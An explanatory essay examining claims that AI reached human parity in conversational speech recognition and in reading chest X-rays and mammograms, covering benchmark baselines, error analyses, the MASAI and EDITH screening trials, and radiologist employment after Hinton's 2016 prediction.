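Researchers at IBM thought 5.9 percent looked high compared with the old figure of 4 percent, so they set up their own measurement with Appen, a transcription company that knew about the experiment. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that Appen chose three native speakers of US English for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, listening three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three transcripts.

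The table gives word error rates in percent for these transcribers, for Microsoft's, and for the systems of the time.

| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, routine work | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
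| Microsoft's system, revised 2016 paper | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1 | Not reported |

IBM used the best transcriber's checked work as the human baseline, with error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. The extra care lowered the human error rate by less than a point on Switchboard and by 4.5 points on CallHome, where even the weakest unchecked transcript had fewer errors than either company's system. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

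Most of the CallHome difference came from missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals might skip words because they were unsure of them or had to work fast. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation, which would have helped them get used to a family's vocabulary and way of speaking.

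Both human baselines favoured the transcribers. IBM picked its best transcriber by looking at scores on the test itself. Microsoft's team adjusted the formatting of the human transcripts by trial and error to remove mismatches with the reference, which Stolcke and Droppo admitted amounted to "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf. They also noted that IBM could have gone further, by hiring more transcribers or letting them confer, and that nobody had a rule for where to stop. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, had earlier found that transcribers of a similar test set disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words when they took extreme care and on 9.6 percent when they worked quickly.

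How carefully the human transcribers should work depends on what the comparison is for. A baseline like Microsoft's suits a company that already buys routine transcription and wants to know whether software would do it as well. To find out whether a machine can recognize speech as well as people can, researchers need the most careful transcribers they can get, and by that standard the 2016 system had not reached parity.

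### Parity again in August 2017

Microsoft's next system reached a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe it in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. It combined seven sets of acoustic models by a kind of vote and used the earlier part of a call to predict the next words. The old system often mistook "uh", which a speaker uses to hold the floor, for "uh-huh", which tells the other person to carry on, and the team corrected for this.

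Microsoft announced that its system had reached IBM's figure of 5.1 percent, which it treated as the new mark for human parity. That figure was the error rate of one person's transcript after a second person had checked it, though the technical report calls it a "multi-transcriber error rate". The Microsoft team left CallHome for future work, although the more careful measurement had changed the result most there. IBM's own system still made one and a half times as many errors on CallHome as the best transcriber.

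The researchers softened their claim when they published it in a journal. The 2016 report has "Achieving Human Parity" in its title, and its abstract refers to "the human error rate". In the journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues changed this to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription". They concluded that speech recognition systems approximated human parity if they had enough training data that matched the test. That condition was easy to meet for Switchboard, because researchers had about 2,000 hours of similar calls to train on.

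### A thin trail into policy

Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, testified before a US Senate subcommittee six weeks after the first announcement. His written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), did not include the parity claim. He credited neural networks with raising the "quality and accuracy" of speech recognition and mentioned live translation in Skype, but gave no error rate. In a passage on employment, he wrote that AI's abilities in "seeing, hearing, and understanding language have grown significantly" and would lead to software for tasks that people had traditionally done. His recommendations, which included research funding, access to government data and worker training, did not depend on a comparison with human transcribers.

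The claim reached defence policy. In January 2017 CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, published a report whose summary lists the previous year's breakthroughs, including "AI speech recognition reached human parity in conversational speech". The summary doesn't identify the test, the error rate or the people used for comparison. CNA used the list as evidence that seeing AI outperform humans on specific tasks had become "almost routine". CNA could not have known about IBM's figures, which came out in March, but Microsoft's caveats had been public since October.

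The trade press had been more careful at the time. Tom's Hardware ended its headline, *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity*, with "Sort Of", and explained that two transcripts with the same error rate can contain different mistakes, some more confusing than others.

A year later the result appeared in Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report*, an annual compilation of AI data. Its list of milestones put Microsoft and IBM close to human parity and described Switchboard as a limited domain. Some retellings left out this limitation. Tech Monitor wrote that the best system recognised speech from phone calls with 95 percent accuracy, "neck-and-neck with human ability". The AI company Veritone went further in a blog post, *Stanford Index Reveals AI Image and Speech Recognition Equaling or Exceeding Human*, which suggested that speech and image recognition were reaching "a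 technological singularity of their own".

Fewer policy documents are known to cite the speech result than the ImageNet figures, which two White House reports printed within three months. The known documents cite the speech result as a sign of general progress, and none bases a rule or a budget on it.

### Where people and machines went wrong

Equal error rates would mean less if the machine's mistakes were stranger than people's, so Stolcke and Droppo compared the 2016 system's errors with those of Microsoft's transcribers. Both made most of their errors on short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "a". Speakers whom the system found hard to transcribe were usually hard for the transcribers too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The one clear difference was the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh", which accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the error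 rate.

The researchers also set up an informal guessing game at a speech research conference. Visitors saw the reference transcript of an utterance beside a human and a machine version, which always differed, and had to say which was the human's. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53 percent, which is consistent with guessing. The visitors could not hear the recordings, and a sample of that size cannot rule out a true success rate of 58 percent, but a large difference in style would probably have shown up.

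IBM had also raised the concern that the system might have learned some speakers' voices, since 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the test also appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine did better on those 36, with an error rate of 5.9 percent against 7.5 percent for the other four. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 6.0 percent against 7.7 percent. The four new speakers were apparently harder to understand, although four people are too few to be sure.

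The system did much worse when a second person joined one end of a CallHome call. It assumed one speaker per side, and its error rates for two of these extra speakers were 37.5 and 64.7 percent. The extra speakers said too little to affect the overall score much, but at a hearing or a family medical appointment, several people may share a microphone for an hour.

### Other speakers, noise and invented text

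The largest gaps appeared when researchers tested speakers who were scarce in the usual data. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews, matched by age and gender, with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27 and 15 percent respectively.

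The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, so region may explain part of the difference. Vocabulary and grammar probably don't explain much of it, because the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high when both groups said identical short phrases. The more likely cause is that the systems were trained on too little African American speech. Horvitz had warned the Senate in 2016 about using systems on populations that differ greatly from those in the training data.

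Even the 15 percent error rate for white speakers is about three times the rate Microsoft announced in 2017. The Switchboard score was a poor guide to the error rate for either group because it came from a research system transcribing telephone calls between strangers, whereas the rates for both groups came from a product transcribing interviews in the field.

Koenecke and colleagues compared groups of speakers but did not test human transcribers, who can have the same weakness. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues played everyday sentences in African American English to court reporters in Philadelphia. The reporters were certified as at least 95 percent accurate, but they fell well short of that on these sentences and often could not explain what the speaker had meant.

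Parity also depends on the language. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) tested Arabic using the best features of the Microsoft and IBM procedures, and found that people still outperformed machines by 3.5 points on average.

Recent systems have outperformed ordinary listeners on noisy speech in some conditions. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared several models with native speakers of British English, who were not professional transcribers, on speech with added noise and speech from people wearing face masks. The large version of Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022, outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise.

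Whisper generates text much as a chatbot does, and it sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke, which older systems hardly ever did. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned. Inventions were more likely in recordings with long pauses.

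Invented sentences barely raise the word error rate. One ten-word invented sentence adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of a 10,000-word transcript, the same as ten wrongly inserted instances of "a". Readers can usually spot a garbled word, but an invented sentence is harder to notice because it looks like the rest of the transcript.

### Systems that now beat transcribers

On Switchboard itself, machines have since passed the commercial transcribers. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed some of the scoring rules, after which the best research system had an error rate of 2.3 percent. That system was clearly more accurate than commercial human transcription on a measure that ignores missing words. Correcting the reference transcripts mattered more than many of the yearly improvements in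 the systems, because at error rates near 5 percent, a good part of the remaining error came from mistakes in those transcripts.

By 2025, widely available products were also accurate for many speakers with foreign accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* tested five of them on people whose first languages included Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. On a measure similar to word error rate, the best had an error rate of about 5 percent on sentences read aloud and 6 percent on stories told freely. The paper compares these results with a human error rate of 5.8 percent, which it takes from earlier studies and describes as about the lowest human transcribers achieve. IBM's best transcriber had a lower error rate than that in 2017, so the older, easier baseline was still in use eight years later.

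The useful comparison for a court is between the software and the court's own reporters, on recordings from its own courtrooms, with separate error rates for the groups of people who testify there. The Switchboard scoring rules suit this purpose poorly because they make hesitations optional. Microsoft deleted hesitations from its output before scoring because leaving them in could only hurt its score. In testimony, a lawyer may want a pause before an answer on the record.

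For a clinic, which words a system gets wrong matters more than its average error rate. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute appointment contains 1,500 words, and a system with a 2 percent error rate gets 30 of them wrong. The note is fine if all 30 are "a" or "the", but one missing "not" or one wrong dose could injure the patient. The clinic could count errors in drug names, doses and negations separately, and invented sentences as their own category. It would also need to keep the audio long enough for doctors to check any line they doubt.

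Public services have less choice about who calls them. A benefits office that routes calls by speech recognition will hear from people on bad lines, in noisy rooms, with speech disorders, or speaking their third language. If the system works for 95 callers in 100 and fails completely for the other five, its average accuracy looks excellent, but those five may lose a payment. Testing on a random sample of real calls would reveal these failures if the office reported the worst results as well as the mean. Callers would also need a quick way to reach a person.

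## Radiology: from X-ray and mammogram tests to workforce forecasts

In 2016, the year of Microsoft's first parity claim, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". His research on neural networks underlay progress in image and speech recognition and later won him a Nobel Prize. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but in the longer quotation in MRI Questions' *Is the singularity near*, he concedes that it might take ten.

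Hinton predicted that AI would take over the reading of images and advised people to stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, thinks that only the prediction fell within Hinton's expertise. Even if the prediction is right, the advice makes sense only if radiologists do little besides read images, the number of images stays roughly the same, and hospitals and insurers will let software work without a doctor. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

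Hinton has since explained the error twice. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to a summary on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He gave a fuller account in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said his idea of the job had come from a former student, a doctor who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton had also failed to foresee that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

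### Missed cancers and false alarms

Someone reading a mammogram can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, so researchers report both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have breast cancer. A radiologist who flags 56 of the 70 has a sensitivity of 80 percent. If the same radiologist has a specificity of 97 percent, about 300 of the 9,930 healthy women will also be called back for more tests. A more cautious radiologist might recall anyone with a faint shadow and find 63 of the cancers, but if specificity fell to 90 percent, nearly 1,000 healthy women would be called back. The more cautious radiologist would therefore find seven more cancers but cause about 700 more false alarms.

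An AI system usually gives each image a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. A system that flagged every patient would find every cancer, so a claim that AI finds more cancers than radiologists means little without the specificity.

Researchers can also summarise performance across every possible threshold with the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing systems, but a clinic has to choose one threshold and accept the errors it produces.

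### CheXNet and four radiologists

A year after Hinton's remark, a Stanford team announced a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) took a 121-layer neural network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

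Software, not radiologists, had labelled those X-rays by searching the accompanying written reports for signs of 14 conditions, including pneumonia. Only about 1.2 percent of the images had the pneumonia label, so a network could have scored well in training by never detecting pneumonia. To prevent this, the team weighted mistakes on pneumonia images roughly 80 times as heavily as mistakes on other images.

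For the comparison with people, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 X-rays. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one specialised in chest imaging. They saw no patient histories and did not know how common pneumonia was in the set.

The score was F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really are positive. If *P* is precision and *S* is sensitivity, then

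F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

Calculating an F1 score requires a set of labels to treat as correct. The team had no biopsies, CT scans or laboratory tests to supply them, so it used the radiologists' own labels. CheXNet's score was the average of four F1 scores, each treating one radiologist's labels as correct. Each radiologist's score was also the average of four F1 scores, three against the other radiologists and one against CheXNet.

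| Reader | F1 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 | 0.309 to 0.453 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 | 0.282 to 0.428 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 | 0.291 to 0.435 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 | 0.390 to 0.492 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 | 0.330 to 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.481 |

CheXNet beat the average of the four radiologists but not the best of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluding zero. The team calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the X-rays, so it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the choice of radiologists.

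F1 without an independent answer key measures agreement. If one reader flags 40 X-rays, another flags 30 and they have 14 in common, F1 is 28/70, or 0.40, no matter whose labels serve as the key. The radiologists' agreement with one another can therefore be calculated from their scores. Each radiologist's score is an average of four comparisons, three with the other radiologists and one with CheXNet. The four scores add up to 1.546, so the comparisons add up to 6.184. The comparisons with CheXNet account for 4 × 0.435, or 1.74, of that total. The remaining 4.444 includes each of the six pairs of radiologists twice, so the average per pair is 4.444/12, or about 0.37.

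Radiologists agreed with each other less (0.37) than they agreed with CheXNet (0.435). A system could achieve this without detecting anything that radiologists miss, because a reader who always gives the typical answer tends to agree with each member of a panel more than the members agree with each other. CheXNet was trained on thousands of reports by many doctors, so it may give such answers.

Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require a side view, which neither the radiologists nor the system had. They also cited earlier findings that radiologists do worse without the patient's history, which was missing here too. The labels themselves were open to dispute. In the team's example, a doctor who knows that the patient has a fever and a cough may write "pneumonia" about a shadow that would otherwise be called an "infiltration" or a "consolidation",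 and ChestX-ray14 treated all three as separate labels. A label could therefore depend on facts about the patient that do not appear in the image, and the software that extracted the labels introduced further errors.

### The same method at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it beyond the hospital that had supplied its training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia on X-rays not used in training.

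| Training X-rays | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from the other training hospital | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Both models trained on X-rays from a single hospital did clearly worse on X-rays from the other training hospital. They also scored lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

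The most revealing result is the AUC of 0.931 in the bottom row. At Mount Sinai, 34 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The networks could do this, because a model trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from either place. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital, so the additional data had done very little to improve its detection of pneumonia.

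The team confirmed the explanation by assembling training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the model scored higher on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

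This distribution shift is more troubling than the one on ImageNet, where every model lost accuracy on new photographs but the ranking hardly changed. Here the model that scored by far the highest on its own test got a good part of that score from detecting where the patient was. Some of the lost accuracy may come from inconsistent labels, because each source produced them differently. Indiana's labels came from curators who read the reports, the NIH's from hand-written rules, and Mount Sinai's from a language model trained on 405 reports.

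### Google's mammogram system

Mammograms allow a better test, because a biopsy can establish whether a woman had cancer. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., January 2020) described a Google system that outperformed radiologists at reading mammograms.

One of their comparisons used decisions American radiologists had made in routine practice. The data covered 3,097 women from one US centre, 22 percent of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 27 months. Because that share is far higher than in ordinary screening, the researchers gave the healthy women extra weight in the calculation. The system's sensitivity was 56.2 percent against the radiologists' 48.1 percent, and its specificity was 84.3 percent against 80.8 percent. It did better on both measures, so it had not simply traded one kind of error for the other.

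In a separate experiment, six radiologists read mammograms, and the system outperformed all of them. Its AUC was 11.5 points above their average. The researchers also simulated the British system of double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the simulation, using AI cut the second reader's workload by 88 percent without a measurable loss of accuracy. McKinney and colleagues concluded only that their evaluation prepared the way for clinical trials.

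The US radiologists' sensitivity was 48 percent, so they missed more than half of the cancers. Part of the reason is the long window, since a tumour found 27 months later may not have been visible on the original image. But Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, noted that both of the radiologists' figures were lower than those in clinical practice in the United States and Europe. The Google system had beaten one centre's radiologists on a difficult set of cases, and its lead over radiologists elsewhere might have been smaller.

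Nobody outside Google could easily repeat the work. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, complained that Google had withheld the computer code. McKinney and colleagues had withheld it because, they said, it had many dependencies on internal tools and hardware. The written description also lacked essential settings, such as the learning rate for two of the system's three networks. The critics accepted that patient data could be hard to share, and suggested releasing the system's predictions alongside the correct labels or letting a few independent investigators check the analysis. In their view, the omissions turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology". They objected to the evidence but did not prove an error, and they thought the system had great potential.

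### The British review of 2021

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British health services, commissioned Freeman and colleagues to find out whether AI was ready for breast screening. They searched for studies published from 2010 to May 2021 and found 12, covering 131,822 women, that met their criteria. None had tested an AI system's accuracy on women as they came in for screening.

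The results depended heavily on the type of study. In five small laboratory studies, with 1,086 women in total, every AI system or AI-assisted radiologist was more accurate than a radiologist working alone. Three larger studies, with 79,910 women in total, compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. In those, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists.

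The largest of the three used mammograms from 68,008 Swedish women. When the best system in an AI competition was set to find as many cancers as the first radiologist, its specificity was 88 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for the radiologist. At those rates, the system would raise 1,200 false alarms in a group of 10,000 healthy women, and the radiologist would raise 330.

The figure of 34 out of 36 includes 31 systems that had entered the same competition, and few hospitals would have bought most of them. The two exceptions were Google's system and one of three commercial products whose makers the researchers did not name. That product found 81.9 percent of cancers when its specificity matched the first radiologist's, compared with 77.4 percent for the radiologist. The other two commercial products found only about 67 percent, so a hospital in 2021 would have learned more from comparing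 the three products than from the overall figure.

The studies may also have counted some of AI's correct answers as false alarms. Women did not have a biopsy when the original radiologist saw nothing suspicious. If the AI system flagged one of these women and a slow-growing cancer appeared after the study's follow-up ended, the researchers would have recorded the AI's answer as wrong. Freeman and colleagues expected this to make the specificity of AI look too low and its sensitivity too high.

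They also examined three experiments in which radiologists read the same mammograms with and without AI. In two of these, each with 14 radiologists, AI raised sensitivity by about 3 percentage points and specificity by 1 or 2. In the third, seven radiologists read mammograms of previously missed cancers, and their sensitivity rose from 51 to 62 percent while specificity fell by about a point. The gains were encouraging but hard to apply to a clinic, because radiologists behave differently in an experiment where many of the images contain cancer and no patient is waiting for the result. The reviewers excluded simulations like Google's because a simulation cannot show how radiologists change their decisions when they work with AI.

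Freeman and colleagues concluded that AI was not specific enough to replace double reading and that only prospective studies could measure its effect in practice. Reviewers in 2026 had much more evidence on the same question. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the technology had gone from proof of concept to randomised evaluation within a decade.

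### A randomised trial in Sweden

The most important of these evaluations is MASAI, a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram. One or two radiologists, depending on the score, then read it with the suspicious areas highlighted.

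*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's screening results. The trial's main question took longer to answer because it concerned interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) answered that question in January 2026.

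| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings, with almost no change in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory comparison because the women were an ordinary screening population, the radiologists' decisions affected patients, and the control group received the standard of care, which all 36 systems in the 2021 review had failed to match.

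The result for interval cancers is favourable but less decisive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in these cancers. The trial found 12 percent fewer with AI (ratio 0.88, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

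The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of about 420 with AI and 262 out of about 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours. Unless chance hid a larger drop in interval cancers, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI.

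Many of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused problems, in which case the women had surgery or drugs they did not need. Screening specialists call this overdiagnosis, and Freeman and colleagues warned in 2021 that AI might increase it by picking up low-grade changes in the milk ducts. The types of cancer found in MASAI are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the increase in the earliest-stage cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began, was high-grade, and none of it was of the lowest grade. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

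MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI alone. That matters because in a Swedish study from the 2021 review, dismissing the 53 percent of women whom an earlier version of Transpara scored lowest would have saved about half of the reading but missed 10 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found.

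### Breast screening in Britain

Britain is now testing AI on a larger scale in the EDITH trial, which the government announced on World Cancer Day in February 2025 (*World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*). The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported at the time that the trial would start in April, with five AI systems at 30 sites. It did not begin until November 2026, in Cambridgeshire. The trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost about £10 million, according to Channel NewsAsia's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

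Two researchers from opposite sides of the earlier debate lead it. Fiona Gilbert, a professor of radiology at Cambridge, worked on the 2020 Google paper. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick was the senior researcher on the 2021 review that found AI unready.

The launch publicity claimed more than the evidence supported. The version in Independent Nurse said that the technology enables one specialist, instead of two, to complete the screening process "safely and efficiently", which the trial has yet to establish. The next sentence was conditional, saying that AI could free up hundreds of radiologists if the trial succeeded. By November 2026 the wording was more cautious. Zhang (2026), in *UK launches large-scale trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, noted that at least one radiologist would continue to read every mammogram.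 The health service would change its procedures only if the evidence showed AI-assisted reading to be as safe and effective as current practice.

The health service's AI award helped to fund a smaller evaluation in the Grampian region of Scotland. AI increased cancer detection by 10.4 percent and could cut the workload by more than 30 percent, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a university notice in Times Higher Education. The company that made the system was a partner in the study. Both gains are smaller than those in MASAI.

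This is the most careful policy response to a superhuman claim so far. Officials commissioned a review before changing the service, the review identified the missing evidence, and the government then paid for a trial that could supply it. But the process was slow, with nearly seven years between Google's paper and the first EDITH mammogram. If AI-supported reading is as good as MASAI suggests, some British women will have missed out on an earlier diagnosis during the wait. Introducing the weaker systems of 2021, however, would have risked thousands of needless recalls.

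Nobody involved is planning for fewer radiologists in the near term. When the trial was about to start recruiting, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed it but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Approval, payment and signatures

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which AI systems companies may sell for medical use. Hinton estimated in his 2026 interview that it had approved about a hundred systems for interpreting scans. That may be too low. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic alone was using more than 250 AI models in radiology by 2025, although the clinic had built some of them itself.

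Approval lets a hospital use a system for a particular purpose but doesn't remove the need for a doctor. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI issue the report alone would therefore lose the fee, however accurate the report was. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis.

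Gans, drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, describes two further obstacles. Companies must seek approval again when they retrain a model, which slows improvement. Insurers also hesitate to cover automated diagnosis, because one fault in a widely used system could harm many more patients than a single careless radiologist would. Gans regards this as a real risk rather than a bureaucratic one.

The products hospitals were buying in 2025 were also narrow. Most could look for only one condition in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have needed dozens of them to get help with even a modest part of a day's work, and would have had to decide which to run. General-purpose models that accept any image and write a free-form answer are not built with this limit, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next decade.

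### More scans and more radiologists

The United States has about 10 percent more practising radiologists than in 2016, when Hinton gave his advice, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The Mayo Clinic, one of the heaviest users of AI in the field, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025.

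Demand for radiologists can grow while AI gets better at reading images, partly because AI affects only some of the job. Gans reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether patients need the scans ordered for them. Some also carry out procedures, such as guiding a needle to a tumour.

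If AI halved the time radiologists spend on diagnosis, it would save them one sixth of the working day, and by a rough calculation each could handle 20 percent more scans. Radiology caseloads in the United States rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so on these assumptions the country would still have needed about 4 percent more radiologists. If AI did all of the diagnosis, two thirds of the work would remain, and the number of scans would have to rise by half before employers needed more staff. The calculation assumes that radiologists' other tasks grow in line with the number of scans, which is truer of talking to doctors than of teaching.

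The other reason is price. Economists call demand elastic if people buy a lot more of something when it gets cheaper. As Hinton now points out, the radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors order more of them. One AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, The Star's reprint of the *New York Times* article.

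Demand for imaging would have grown even without AI, because Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so AI can't account for all of the extra scans. Hospitals might also have hired even more radiologists without AI. The employment figures show that the collapse Hinton forecast did not happen, but they can't show how many jobs AI has added or removed.

Technology executives now cite radiology as evidence against mass unemployment from AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has argued that pessimists confused the task of reading scans with the whole job. Gans goes further and compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. He reasons that because their work looked especially exposed to AI, their survival should make people more confident about other jobs.

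That inference is weaker than it looks, because radiologists have so far faced narrow tools and payment rules that require a physician, and most workers have no such rule. Hinton contrasts radiology with call centres, where he says people will not make many more calls about their bills if answers become cheaper. His interviewer replied that some companies now let staff spend longer on difficult calls, so even that example is debatable. A forecast for any occupation would need to estimate how much of the work AI can do, how demand responds to price and who is legally allowed to sign off the result, none of which a benchmark score measures.

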